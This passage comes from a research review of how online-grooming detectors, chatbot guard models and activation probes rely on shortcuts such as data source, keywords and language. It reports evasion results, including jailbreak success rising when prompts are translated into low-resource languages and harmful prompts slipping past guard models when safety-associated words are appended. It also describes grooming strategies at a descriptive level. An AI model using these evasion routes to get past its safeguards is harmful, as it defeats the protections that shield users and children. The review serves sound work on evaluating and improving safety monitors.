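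| Distance of messages from midnight | 0.54 | harmless user |
| Share of sexual words | 0.31 | harmless user |

The number of people in a conversation has more than four times the weight of the next feature. Parapar and colleagues suggest that predators avoid groups in order to isolate their victims. That is plausible, but the weight may also reflect where the data came from. IRC channels can hold many people, whereas the Perverted Justice chats are between an offender and a decoy. About 97% of the users in the training data came from IRC, so a classifier that cleared everyone who chatted in groups would get most harmless users right. On a service for private messages between two people, the feature would be useless because it would have the same value in every conversation.

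But the weight exaggerates the feature's effect on some verdicts. Rescaling divides the feature by its range, so if the busiest users averaged 102 people per conversation, going from two people to three would change the score by only 0.09. The good results from activity measures alone are stronger evidence than the weight that the classifier could reach many of its verdicts without the content.

Omegle chats, like grooming chats, have only two people, so the classifier had to tell them apart by something other than the number of participants. One of the strongest signs of a harmless user was an abbreviation for asking a stranger's age, sex and location, a result Parapar and colleagues attribute to Omegle. An adult who used the abbreviation with a child would therefore look less suspicious to this classifier, although finding out a child's age is a common early step in grooming.

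Some of the classifier's strongest signs of a predator were misspellings of everyday words. The training data had only 142 predators, so the habits of a few people can affect the weights, and recall did fall from 81% in training to 67% on the test data. Other signs, such as words for places, directions and times, relate more directly to the harm because an offender who wants to meet a child has to arrange where and when.

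The small weight on sexual words counts towards a harmless label, presumably because of the Omegle chats. For this classifier at least, that is evidence against the theory that PAN-2012 classifiers just detect sexual talk, but it isn't conclusive because individual sexual words have their own weights.

These weights show which features the classifier used, but not whether each feature reflected grooming or the source of the chats. To find out, researchers would need to check whether the classifier also flags harmless chats between the same decoys and other adults. The Perverted Justice archive can't be used for this because it consists of chats with convicted predators.

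### ChatCoder2 and PANC

PAN-2012 consists of short segments in no particular order, so it's impossible to tell how early in a conversation a detector would have raised an alarm. ChatCoder2, which McGhee and colleagues created in 2011, has 497 complete grooming chats, also from Perverted Justice. In 155 of them, individual messages carry labels for three phases: exchanging personal information, grooming, and approaching the victim. But ChatCoder2 has no harmless chats, so it can't be used on its own to measure false alarms.

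Vogt and colleagues built PANC by combining grooming chats from ChatCoder2 with harmless segments from PAN-2012. They also cut the grooming chats into segments for training and for measuring accuracy. PANC has 32,510 segments, of which 3,179 (9.8%) are grooming. It excludes segments that have fewer than six messages, more than 150 messages, or more or fewer than two participants. Because every conversation now has two participants, a classifier can't use the number of participants to detect grooming. That number was the feature with the largest weight in the classifier of Parapar and colleagues.

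The new dataset still has the other main weakness, which is that its harmful and harmless chats come from different sites and only the harmful ones involve decoys. Length is also a cue, since grooming segments average 64 messages and harmless ones 36. Vogt and colleagues note that the only intimate harmless chats are between strangers on Omegle. A detector therefore sees no examples of harmless intimacy between people who know each other, which they expect to cause false alarms.

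The complete grooming chats average 2,075 messages, but PANC has no complete harmless chats to compare them with. Vogt and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on segments and speed on complete grooming chats. They acknowledge that they don't know how well accuracy on segments predicts accuracy on whole chats. A detector that rechecks a chat after each message has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 26% of harmless chats with 30 segments (1 − 0.99³⁰). Errors within one chat are probably not independent, so the real figure could be lower, but PANC lacks the data to measure it.

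One of the detectors that Vogt and colleagues built on BERT had a recall of 96% and a precision of 82%. In complete grooming chats, it raised the alarm after a median of 18 messages. In the ChatCoder2 chats with labelled messages, by contrast, it took a median of 90 messages for about 20 grooming messages to appear. The detector may have recognised early signs of grooming that the labels don't capture, or it may have recognised that the chat came from Perverted Justice, which would be possible from the first few lines.

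Researchers still depend on this data. In *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (2025), Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues ran all their experiments on PANC. They wrote that only two distinct datasets were available, PAN-2012 and ChatCoder2. Vogt and colleagues know of one earlier study that used real grooming chats, from the children's game MovieStarPlanet, but its data isn't public.

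### Decoys, police officers and children

A decoy has to imitate a child convincingly while following rules that don't apply to real children. *The DVL in the Details*, Ringenberg's 2021 doctoral thesis, compares decoys, police officers and real victims at each stage of grooming. Ringenberg explains that decoys and officers are not allowed to make the first contact, suggest a meeting or begin sexual talk, so the offender in a sting chat has to take each of these steps. Decoys and officers also want to gather evidence, so they often respond warmly to messages that most people would find awkward or inappropriate.

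Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2024), in *Are You a Cop?*, compared officers' chats with those of real minors and found four themes that made offenders suspect they were talking to an officer. If people can notice such differences during a chat, a classifier trained on thousands of messages may be able to as well. Detecting decoys would help it classify chats in PAN-2012 and PANC, because chats with decoys are always labelled "grooming" in those datasets.

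Real and pretended victims may also differ in how often they hedge, by expressing doubt or avoiding commitment, and the offender's language may change with the person who replies. In *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025) cite a comparison of stings with real victims' conversations as evidence that uncertain language varies within the stages of grooming. They also found in their own experiments that a model's errors differed between chats involving victims, officers and decoys.

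Sting chats also lack some behavior found in real grooming. Vogt and colleagues cite linguistic studies that found no forceful persuasion or extortion in the Perverted Justice chats, although both occur in real cases. Lykousas and Patsakis add that adult decoys couldn't send pictures or appear on camera when an offender asked. They expect the data to include few offenders who want images quickly, because those offenders would give up and look for someone else. A detector trained on sting chats may therefore have had few examples of offenders who threaten children or demand images within minutes.

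These findings come from several kinds of comparison and don't establish how much each difference matters to a detector. They do suggest that decoys' chats differ from children's chats in more than the age of the person the offender is talking to. The steps an offender needs to take, such as asking for a picture or a meeting, should appear in both, so a detector that relied on those steps would be less affected by the use of decoys' chats in place of children's.

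### Chatbot data

Datasets of conversations with chatbots have similar problems, even though their creators can write examples to meet their own specifications. CoSafe contains 1,800 sessions, and a rule that only counts user turns gets a perfect AUROC on it. Mishra and colleagues describe its two classes as gradual and direct attacks. A gradual attack needs several turns while a direct one needs only one, so the labels almost guarantee a difference in length.

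The shorter sessions are attacks too, so the perfect score doesn't measure how well harmful sessions can be told from harmless ones. To make a fairer comparison, Mishra and colleagues combined 750 of CoSafe's gradual attacks with 222 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats between people and chatbots. All 972 sessions have three user turns, so counting turns now gives an AUROC of 0.5. On this set, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.997.

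Matching the lengths reintroduced the problem with PAN-2012, because the harmful sessions now come from one source and the harmless ones from another. The two guard models were not trained on this set, so they can't have learned from it to tell the two sources apart. They could still benefit if people testing a chatbot write differently from ordinary users and the guards already associate that style with harm.

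The researchers' own benchmark, which pairs harmful sessions with harmless ones on the same topic, has the opposite flaw, because an accidental difference between the two hides the harm. In one group of harmful sessions, the user gathers scattered details about a fictional person, while in the harmless versions the user asks about historical figures such as Marie Curie. A tool that counts names of people and places finds more of them in the harmless sessions, so the part of the detector that tracks accumulated personal information can score those sessions as riskier. A detector based on a sound idea could therefore do badly because of the benchmark.

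Guard models can also learn from the wording of replies, such as the refusals common in replies labelled safe. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited the wording of requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests for testing whether chatbots refuse. They made word clouds of the 40 most frequent words, pairs of words and three-word phrases, and found that openly alarming expressions were unusually common. Many requests name the crime outright or say that the writer wants to avoid being caught. Golchin and Wetter argue that even unskilled wrongdoers rarely write like this.

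Golchin and Wetter's evidence for that claim is weaker than their evidence of repetition. A word cloud shows which expressions are frequent, but someone still has to decide which are alarming, and they count phrases as ordinary as "step-by-step instructions". They also did not compare the requests with a sample of real harmful ones. To test for repetition, they measured how similar the requests were to one another and did the same for equally large samples of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. Even at a threshold of 0.99, more than 11% were almost exact copies. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at the 0.85 threshold, although its mathematics sample had only 3.5%.

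With this much repetition, a high score on AdvBench may mean that a system handles a few kinds of request, each counted many times. If a developer split such a collection at random into training and test data, near-copies would also end up in both. But AdvBench and HarmBench consist of single requests for testing chatbots, not conversations for training monitors. The audit also examined only harmful requests, so it can't show whether a classifier could use alarming words as a shortcut. That depends on whether the harmless examples a developer adds contain fewer of them.

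### From an available shortcut to a learned one

An audit alone can't show which cues a detector learned. Suppose every grooming chat in a dataset contains a request for a meeting and involves a decoy, and no harmless chat has either feature. A detector that recognises the request, one that recognises the decoy and one that uses both would all classify every chat the same way, so no score on that dataset could distinguish them.

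A detector's design affects which rule it is likely to learn. Vogt and colleagues suggest that BERT, unlike detectors that ignore context, may recognise grooming even when the language is indirect. This is plausible, but BERT can also represent subtler differences between sources than a word counter can.

Chats that break the link between a cue and its label help show whether a detector relies on that cue. The sexual conversations from Omegle do this for sexual topics, since a detector that flagged all sexual talk would wrongly flag them. PAN-2012 has no chats that do the same for decoys. Auditors can only look for cues that someone has thought of, so harmful and harmless chats matched for length, topic and vocabulary may still differ in a way nobody has checked.

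## How detectors fare on conversations from another source

A transfer test can show that a detector relies on a shortcut even if nobody knows which cue it uses. Researchers train the detector on conversations from one source, then compare its scores on other conversations from that source and on conversations from a different one. If the detector relies on a rule that works only on the first source, it should score lower on the second.

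A detector may also do worse on conversations from another source because they are harder to judge. Researchers can check this by training another detector on those conversations. If it does well, the conversations contained enough evidence and the first detector missed it. Scores may also drop because the people who labelled the new conversations followed different rules.

A detector's precision can drop on a new source simply because fewer of the conversations there are harmful. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful conversations and flags 5% of harmless ones on both sources. If half of the first source is harmful, 95% of the conversations flagged there are harmful. If only 5% of the second source is harmful, that share falls to 49%. Recall can also drop because all the scores shift. If every conversation from the new source scores 0.2 lower, recall falls at the old threshold but AUROC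 stays the same, and the operator can restore recall by lowering the threshold.

### A grooming detector that seemed to transfer

In *Enhanced Online Grooming detection employing Context Determination and Message-Level Analysis*, Street, Ihianle and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on Perverted Justice chats and tested them on PAN-2012. Their method looks for an adult talking to a child. It scores each message as adult or child, runs a significance test on each speaker's messages, and flags the chat if one speaker's messages are significantly adult and the other's significantly child. The version based on the encoder RoBERTa also ignores messages it classifies with low confidence. The other two versions in the table use word counts.

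| Model | Messages correct, Perverted Justice | Messages correct, PAN-2012 | Grooming chats caught, Perverted Justice | Grooming chats caught, PAN-2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 88.8% | 67.2% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.0% | 63.4% | 77.1% | 61.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 74.7% | 61.4% | 75.8% | 53.8% |

RoBERTa became much worse at judging messages but hardly any worse at judging chats. A chat contains many messages, so the model can misjudge many of them and still judge the chat correctly. If a speaker sends 200 messages and the model gets 67% of them right, it judges about 134 correctly, far more than the 100 expected from guessing. RoBERTa also flagged only 26 of 10,336 harmless chats.

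Street and colleagues conclude that the method is robust, based on F1 scores of 0.973 and 0.960. The first score is inflated because the Perverted Justice test set had no harmless chats, so false alarms were impossible. A bigger problem is that the two sources overlap. PAN-2012 contains 80% of an earlier version of the Perverted Justice archive, and the researchers trained on the whole archive before testing on PAN-2012. Many of the grooming chats in that test were therefore probably in the training data, although the harmless chats were new.

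The overlap also makes the drop in message accuracy puzzling, since a model should do better than usual on messages it was trained on. Part of the drop may come from wrong labels rather than from the detector. In PAN-2012's grooming chats, 68% of messages are labeled as the predator's, a share that Street and colleagues think is unlikely to be right.

Because all of these grooming chats involve decoys, the model learned to distinguish offenders from adults posing as children. Street and colleagues point out that the decoys used an abbreviation for laughter far more than children probably do today. Street and colleagues also expect current grooming chats to differ more from both datasets than the datasets differ from each other.

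### Police officers, victims and decoys

Unlike most researchers, Bihani and colleagues had chats between offenders and real victims, along with chats involving police officers and decoys. Their risk score uses twelve grooming strategies that Ringenberg had labelled in her thesis, including secrecy, coercion, compliments and requests for images. In each run of three messages, a strategy scores 0 if absent, 0.5 if partly present and 1 if fully present. These scores are added together, so a clear demand for secrecy and a partial compliment make 1.5.

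The researchers fine-tuned Sentence-BERT, an encoder that gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, to predict this score. They also sorted the runs into moderate, significant and severe risk, using three overlapping curves centred on scores of 0.2, 1 and 2. Each run is assigned the highest risk level whose curve exceeds 0.5 at the run's score. As printed, the curves for significant and severe risk peak below this threshold, at 0.40 and 0.16, so the researchers presumably rescaled them, and the exact boundaries are unclear.

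The table gives the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Predicting 1 when the actual score is 3 gives a squared error of 4.

| Risk level | Police chats | Victim chats | Decoy chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1.881 | 1.282 | 1.188 |
| Significant | 1.211 | 1.360 | 1.748 |
| Severe | 6.589 | 9.096 | 7.762 |
| Overall | 3.552 | 3.425 | 3.217 |

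Bihani and colleagues read the severe runs that the model got wrong and found that many contained no openly sexual or predatory language. They conclude that the model had learned surface associations and missed indirect manipulation. That may be right, but they didn't count these cases or compare them with severe runs that the model scored correctly. If such language is just as rare in those runs, its absence can't explain the errors.

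Squared error would be higher for severe runs even if wording played no part. If the overall figures average over all runs, about 27% of the runs in victim chats must have been severe. Suppose that 27% of runs score 4 and the rest score 0.5. A model that ignores the text and always predicts the average, 1.445, has a squared error of 6.5 on the high-scoring runs and 0.9 on the others. This sevenfold difference is about the same as the one between severe and moderate runs in victim chats. The researchers don't compare their model with one like this, which they would need to do to show that wording matters.

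The researchers also write that the model trained on victim chats did worse than the other two, but this is true only for severe runs. Overall, the error was highest for police chats, apparently because they contained more severe runs (between 35% and 44%, by the same reasoning). Neither comparison shows how a detector trained on chats with decoys performs on chats with children, because the researchers trained and tested each model within a single group. They could have tested this with the same chats by training on decoys and testing on victims.

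A companion study, *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025), looks more closely at indirect and coded language. Bihani and Rayz trained three encoders to sort runs of four messages into the same three levels. They report that the encoders had trouble with the riskier runs, but every encoder did worst on the middle level, significant risk, in every group. F1 ranged from 0.26 to 0.49 for that level and from 0.53 to 0.82 for severe risk. This may have nothing to do with coded language, because a middle level is easy to confuse with the levels on either side.

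Bihani and Rayz blame misspellings, abbreviations and emojis, which produce words missing from the encoder's vocabulary. Such words made up 30.8% of decoy chats, where the encoders did worst. But the encoders did slightly better on police chats than on victim chats, even though police chats had more of these words (26.7% against 20.7%). Three groups are too few to settle whether unfamiliar words explain the results. Still, real victims' chats had the fewest, so a detector trained on decoy chats would learn from spelling that is less typical of chats with the people it is supposed to protect.

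### Which behaviours a detector can recognise

Offenders on any platform need to do some of the same things, such as build trust or arrange a meeting, so a detector that recognised these behaviours should transfer better. Cook, Zilka and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Children from Online Exploitation*, tested whether a model can learn them from a single source. Two forensic psychologists spent over 600 hours labelling 6,771 offender messages from 24 Perverted Justice chats by which of eleven communication strategies they used. The researchers fine-tuned a large version of RoBERTa on 70% of the messages and tested it on 20%. The same offenders probably appear in both parts, which makes this test easier than one on chats from another source.

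The model did well at recognising attempts to keep the conversation going, with an F1 of 0.87, but 73% of the messages had that label. It reached 0.61 for both rapport and sexual topics. It did worst on challenge, which covers confrontation and mock insults (0.28); encouragement, which covers flirting and acting as a mentor (0.32); and mitigation, which means making sex seem normal or playing down the age difference (0.40).

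The model did badly partly because some categories were rare. Mitigation appeared in 3% of messages and challenge in 5%. But the model also did badly on encouragement, which was more common at 8%. Cook and colleagues read about a tenth of the test messages and found that the model relied on short, casual words of agreement, which offenders often used without encouraging anything. This is a shortcut in the strict sense, though the evidence for it is informal. The model did better on risk management, which was as rare as challenge, mainly because it recognised attempts to find out whether a parent was around, a cue much more closely related to the harm.

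Some failures occurred because the model had too little context. A greeting or a question about someone's holiday is hard to recognise as rapport-building without the messages before it. When the researchers also gave the model the four preceding messages, recall rose from 52% to 81% for rapport and from 50% to 67% for negotiation.

The model also agreed less with people than people agreed with each other. For four of the strategies, including mitigation and challenge, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) averaged 0.91 between two sets of human labels and 0.58 between the model and a person. The 0.91 may be too high, because one author produced the second set by checking existing labels instead of labeling from scratch.

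In another experiment, the model picked out passages for an expert to accept or reject. About 94% of the resulting labels were correct, but they covered only 52% of the behaviours present, or 63% when the expert saw three passages for each behaviour instead of one.

### Guard models in other languages

Researchers can study a change of language without access to children's chats. Developers train guard models mostly on English, and there is good evidence that this makes the models perform worse in other languages. *CultureGuard* (2025) compared two guards built on the same base model. The one trained on English averaged 64.2 across languages, and the one trained on multilingual data averaged 81.7, so the lower score wasn't simply due to hard test conversations.

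How large the losses look depends on the test. In *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025), the larger Llama Guard 3 scored between 74.6 and 79.9 on one benchmark across six languages. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 had recall of only 58% and 29% on two multilingual sets of prompts, although about 95% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. Lowering the threshold might help a guard with so few false alarms and so many misses, but only if the guard scores harmful prompts higher than harmless ones.

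*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) measured that ranking in eleven languages, using public hate speech tests that native speakers had written or checked. The harmful statements were hateful but contained no slurs or swearing. Many of the harmless ones contained words associated with hate, for example because they quoted and condemned hate speech. The table gives AUROC for four of the five systems. The last column gives native speakers' balanced accuracy, which can be compared with the other columns because it equals AUROC for a yes-or-no judgement.

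| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger guards are much better than the small one in English and Spanish. But they are barely better than guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters (as people often write it online), and no threshold can fix that. The toxicity classifier's scores also shift with the language. Its typical score for a harmless statement was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold treats the two languages very differently.

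The fifth system, a list of offensive words, matched nothing in the Hindi statements because its Hindi entries were in a different script. It therefore flagged no harmless statements and missed every hateful one.

Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems decide "largely on form". The English results support this for the word list and the toxicity classifier, which did no better than chance at ranking statements chosen to make vocabulary misleading. The conclusion is less convincing for PolyGuard, which scored 0.87 on those statements, because a system that relied on vocabulary alone would not score that high. PolyGuard may fail in Arabic because it falls back on vocabulary or because it understands Arabic poorly, and the test results don't show which. The tests also use single statements, and developers built the three guards to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech. All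 three researchers have ties to a company that develops detectors of harmful behaviour, and they acknowledge an interest in the argument.

Translating text first can help show whether a detector fails because it reads the language poorly or because it doesn't recognise the harm. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a language model judged toxicity better in six of seven low-resource languages when the text was machine-translated first. This suggests that much of the problem in those six languages was reading the text.

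### Does wording explain the gap between languages?

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the causes statistically. They studied chatbots' own refusals, not separate monitors, by giving 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 16 models from five companies. Varying the settings that control randomness gave 61 configurations, and each answered every prompt ten times. The researchers then fitted a model borrowed from educational testing:

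P(safe reply) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. θ is how safe the chatbot is in general, and δ adjusts this for the language. β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English. γ is how much harder the language makes prompts in general, and τ is any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. α sets how sharply the prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones. If α is 1, θ is 2, β is 1 and the rest are 0, the chance of a safe reply is 73%. Raising τ to 1 lowers this chance to 50%.

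To test the effect of surface wording, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate how obviously harmful each prompt looked in English. The ratings did not correlate significantly with τ. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, and the length of the translated text explained almost none. But a few bad translations had large effects, such as one that turned a question about selling drugs into one about selling medicine.

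This is evidence against the idea that prompts lose their protection in translation because they look harmless, but not evidence that chatbots ignore surface wording. If mild wording makes a prompt equally hard to refuse in every language, the statistical model attributes the effect to β and τ doesn't change. The rating describes the English text, so it can't show whether a translation lost an alarming word.

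English was the least safe language in 22 of the study's 61 configurations, so the usual assumption that it is the safest does not always hold. The 22 included all 16 configurations of Grok, which gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether comprehension failures in the other languages explained Grok's results, but correcting for them changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

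### When an adversary can use the mismatch

When a detector fails on conversations from another source, the failure points to a difference between the two sources. An adversary can exploit that difference only if they can produce it themselves and still get what they want. An offender doesn't decide whether the person replying writes like a decoy or like a child, so if a detector trained on decoys misses abuse of real children because of that difference, the failure is serious but isn't evasion.

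Chatbot users can choose their language. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages raised their success rate in getting past one chatbot's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. For the 22 configurations that Zhang and colleagues found least safe in English, switching to another language would on average make a harmful reply less likely. Someone planning to exploit a language gap would have to know which language the system is less safe in.

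An adult grooming a child has to write in a language the child reads. Sabadin and colleagues found no study that compares grooming detectors across languages using matched harmful and harmless messages. If those detectors have the same weakness as the guard models, a child who chats in Hindi written in Latin letters is less protected than one who chats in English, even when the offender isn't trying to evade detection.

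## What controlled edits show about the cues detectors use

A controlled edit can show which cue a detector relied on, unlike a test on conversations from another source. Researchers change one feature of a text, leave everything else the same, and compare the detector's classifications before and after.

Harmful and harmless texts can each contain a given cue or lack it, which makes four kinds of text. If the cue is an alarming word, examples might be:

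| | Alarming word present | Alarming word absent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm present | A blunt request for help with a poisoning | The same request in mild wording |
| Harm absent | A question about how to kill a computer process | A request for a soup recipe |

Most training and test data comes from two of these cells, the blunt request and the soup recipe, where the word and the harm are both present or both absent. A detector that recognises harm and one that only matches words give the same verdicts there. Results in the two mixed cells show which rule a detector follows, because a word matcher misses the mild request and flags the question about the computer.

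A detector can also follow both rules to some degree. Suppose it flags 95% of texts that have the harm and the word, 5% of texts that have neither, 40% of harmful texts without the word, and 60% of harmless texts with it. Adding the word raises the flag rate by 55 percentage points, whether the text is harmful (40% to 95%) or harmless (5% to 60%). Adding the harm raises it by only 35 points. The detector would still be 95% accurate on an ordinary test in which every text has either both the harm and the word or neither.

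A detector that relies on a cue may flag harmless texts that contain it, which burdens ordinary users, and miss harmful texts that lack it, which helps adversaries. Researchers have studied the false alarms more, probably because harmless text is easy to write and safe to publish, while removing a cue from a harmful request may also remove the harm. False alarms can show that a detector relies on a cue, but they don't measure how easy the detector is to evade. An edit can also change a verdict just by making the text longer or odder, so a careful study includes control edits, such as adding an irrelevant sentence.

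### Probes and harmless rewrites

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, applied this method to probes, the small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They withdrew their first version because of errors in the experimental procedure and posted corrected results in December 2025. The probes used activations from the open models Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, and were over 98% accurate on prompts from the collections they were trained on.

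Accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar collections. In one comparison, the researchers trained probes on everyday instructions from the Alpaca collection and harmful prompts from BeaverTailsEval, then tested them on AdvBench. Every AdvBench request is harmful, so accuracy there is the same as recall. It ranged from 23% to 46%, depending on the model and on which of its layers supplied the activations.

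A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words scored between 0.84 and 1.00 on the familiar data, close to the probes' scores. The data could therefore be sorted fairly well without using meaning, so a high score on it is poor evidence that a classifier uses meaning. The similar scores don't prove that the probes also count words, because different rules can produce the same score.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had a language model make harmful prompts harmless by replacing each dangerous term with a harmless word that looked or sounded similar, while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "laundering money" might become "laundering clothes". Accuracy on these prompts, meaning the share that a probe correctly classified as harmless, was 60 to 90 percentage points lower than on the familiar data. For three types of classifier using Gemma's activations,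 it fell to between 23% and 30%, so they flagged at least 70% of the harmless rewrites.

The researchers then paraphrased the rewrites, keeping the harmless meaning but changing the sentence patterns. Accuracy on Gemma's activations recovered to 82.7% for a linear probe and 90.2% for a small neural network. Both versions were harmless, so the phrasing must have caused many of the false alarms. Alarming words also had an effect. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, the probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of those questions.

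These effects are large, and the paraphrase step makes them hard to explain by a general tendency to flag unfamiliar text. However, some rewrites must read oddly, since a word chosen for its sound may not fit its context. The edited texts are also all harmless. If harmless requests lose their suspicious score when rephrased, harmful ones may too, but this experiment did not test rephrased harmful requests.

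### Activations, training or pooling

The probes may have failed because the activations contain too little information about harm, or because training didn't require the probes to use the information that was there. Developers can fix only the second problem with better examples, because a probe can't use information that its input lacks.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to the probes. When they asked the same three language models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified between 96.5% and 100% correctly in each of four collections. One was AdvBench, so the models could recognise the kind of request the probes had mostly missed. But the collections consist of everyday instructions and openly harmful requests, so a model that only matched alarming words would also do well. To show that they understand harm better than the probes do, the models would also have had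 to judge the harmless rewrites. The results of *Prompted to Discriminate* suggest that asking for a verdict may also change the activations.

In the same study's plot of the activations, harmful prompts fell into the same clusters as their harmless rewrites. The activations could still contain information about harm that the plot leaves out, because it shows only the few directions in which they vary most, and those may reflect sentence form. The researchers also report that all layers fail in much the same way. But in all three models, recall on AdvBench was higher at the middle and last layers than at the first, which is closest to the raw words. For Llama, it rose from 23% at the first layer to 42% at the last. The later activations may therefore contain more that is relevant to harm, although recall stayed below half in every case. Safety training made little difference, as probes on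 models with and without it differed by at most five points.

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports an even more extreme dependence on words. Its probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. Chance is 0.5. Below 0.10, harmless prompts outscored harmful ones in more than 90% of pairs, so the remaining text still separated the two groups, but in the wrong direction. This result does not settle whether the probes relied on shallow cues, because deleting words can also delete the harm. For example, a request for help with a weapon may no longer be dangerous without the weapon's name.

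A second test in the same work avoids that problem by pairing harmful and harmless prompts that share a vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes also had trouble with these pairs. The proposed remedy, contrastive intent probing, trains the probe on such pairs. Because both prompts in a pair use the same words, the probe can't reduce its training error by counting words and has to find some other difference. In a preliminary pilot, the method made probes substantially more robust on same-vocabulary pairs than standard training did.

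If this result holds up, training is at least partly at fault, because a probe can only improve by using information already in its activations. But the test pairs were of the same kind as the training pairs. Anyone who writes hundreds of pairs is likely to signal harmless intent in a few recurring ways, perhaps by mentioning a class or a novel, and a probe could learn those signals instead of the old keywords. Testing the probe on pairs by other writers would help rule this out.

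Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data doesn't always solve the problem. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), which has several co-authors from Anthropic, reports that probes trained on the *Constitutional Classifiers++* data still raised false alarms on harmless biology, even though that data included a great deal of harmless material from the relevant sciences. The paper attributes part of the problem to pooling, the way a probe combines the scores of many tokens into one verdict. Common methods give the highest-scoring tokens most of the weight, so a single pathogen's name can decide the verdict on a long, harmless exchange.

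Their alternative averages the scores in every window of 16 consecutive tokens, then averages the eight highest windows. During training, it also penalises uneven scores within harmless exchanges, which discourages isolated spikes. They evaluated it with a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the lower end. For probes on Llama-3.1, averaging the top eight windows raised this score on biology conversations from 65% to 79%, and adding the penalty raised it to 82%. The method reduces the influence of a single word but doesn't remove it, because the windows overlap and one very high-scoring word can still raise eight of them at once.

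To test that influence, the researchers took about 64 terms associated with biological weapons and had a language model place each one in up to 12 harmless contexts, such as a crossword clue or a request for a translation. They kept the 448 prompts that another model rated as clearly innocent. Every probe had a lower AUROC with these as the harmless examples than on the ordinary tests. The new pooling method beat the older one by 1.5 points with Llama and 2.7 with Qwen3, compared with less than one point on the ordinary biology tests with either model. It therefore helped more where keywords were misleading, but its AUROC still fell. Most of the probes also wrongly flagged people asking for tips on a video game about spreading a disease.

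A language model that He and colleagues fine-tuned as a classifier lost about as much performance on the keyword prompts as the probes did. This model took the text directly as input, and fine-tuning could change its internal processing, so the weakness isn't limited to probes.

### Keywords in guard models

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for the same weakness in guard models. They began by finding the words most strongly linked to each label in the training data. For a word w and a label y, they calculated

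LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log[p(y | w) / p(y)]

Here p(w, y) is how often the word and the label occur together, p(y) is how common the label is overall, and p(y | w) is how common the label is among texts with the word. If half of all texts are harmful but 80% of those with a certain word are, the ratio of p(y | w) to p(y) is 1.6, and its natural logarithm is 0.47. If the word and the label occur together 2% of the time, the LMI is 0.0094. Multiplying by p(w, y) keeps rare words from dominating the list. In the training data for WildGuard, a widely used guard model, question words and the question mark were most typical of safe prompts, because safe prompts tended to be questions and harmful ones commands.

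The researchers then assembled strings of up to 100 randomly chosen words associated with harm. The strings expressed no request, so the correct verdict was "safe". WildGuard and NemoGuard, a guard from Nvidia, flagged these strings more often as they got longer, and more often than equally long strings of random words. This shows that the words alone can trigger the guards. But meaningless strings are unlike the guards' normal input, and the guards might rely on individual words only when there is no sentence to interpret.

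The other experiment is closer to evasion because the prompts remain harmful. The researchers appended up to 100 words associated with safety to each of 683 harmful prompts. WildGuard then missed 20 prompts and NemoGuard missed 135. Judging by the two classifiers' recall on the same benchmark, they would have missed about 5 and 40 without the added words. The extra words got roughly another 2% of the prompts past WildGuard and 14% past NemoGuard. This is a real weakness in NemoGuard, though far smaller than the one Lowd and Meek found in spam filters, which they also defeated by adding words.

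Tasawong and colleagues also compared the vocabulary of six benchmarks with that of WildGuard's training data. They argue that WildGuard wrongly rejects more safe prompts when a benchmark's vocabulary differs more from the training data. The figures fit this only loosely. Safe prompts in JailbreakBench contain the smallest share of safety-associated words (3.7%), yet WildGuard's precision is higher there (68.8%) than on three of the other benchmarks. Precision also depends on what share of each benchmark's prompts are harmful.

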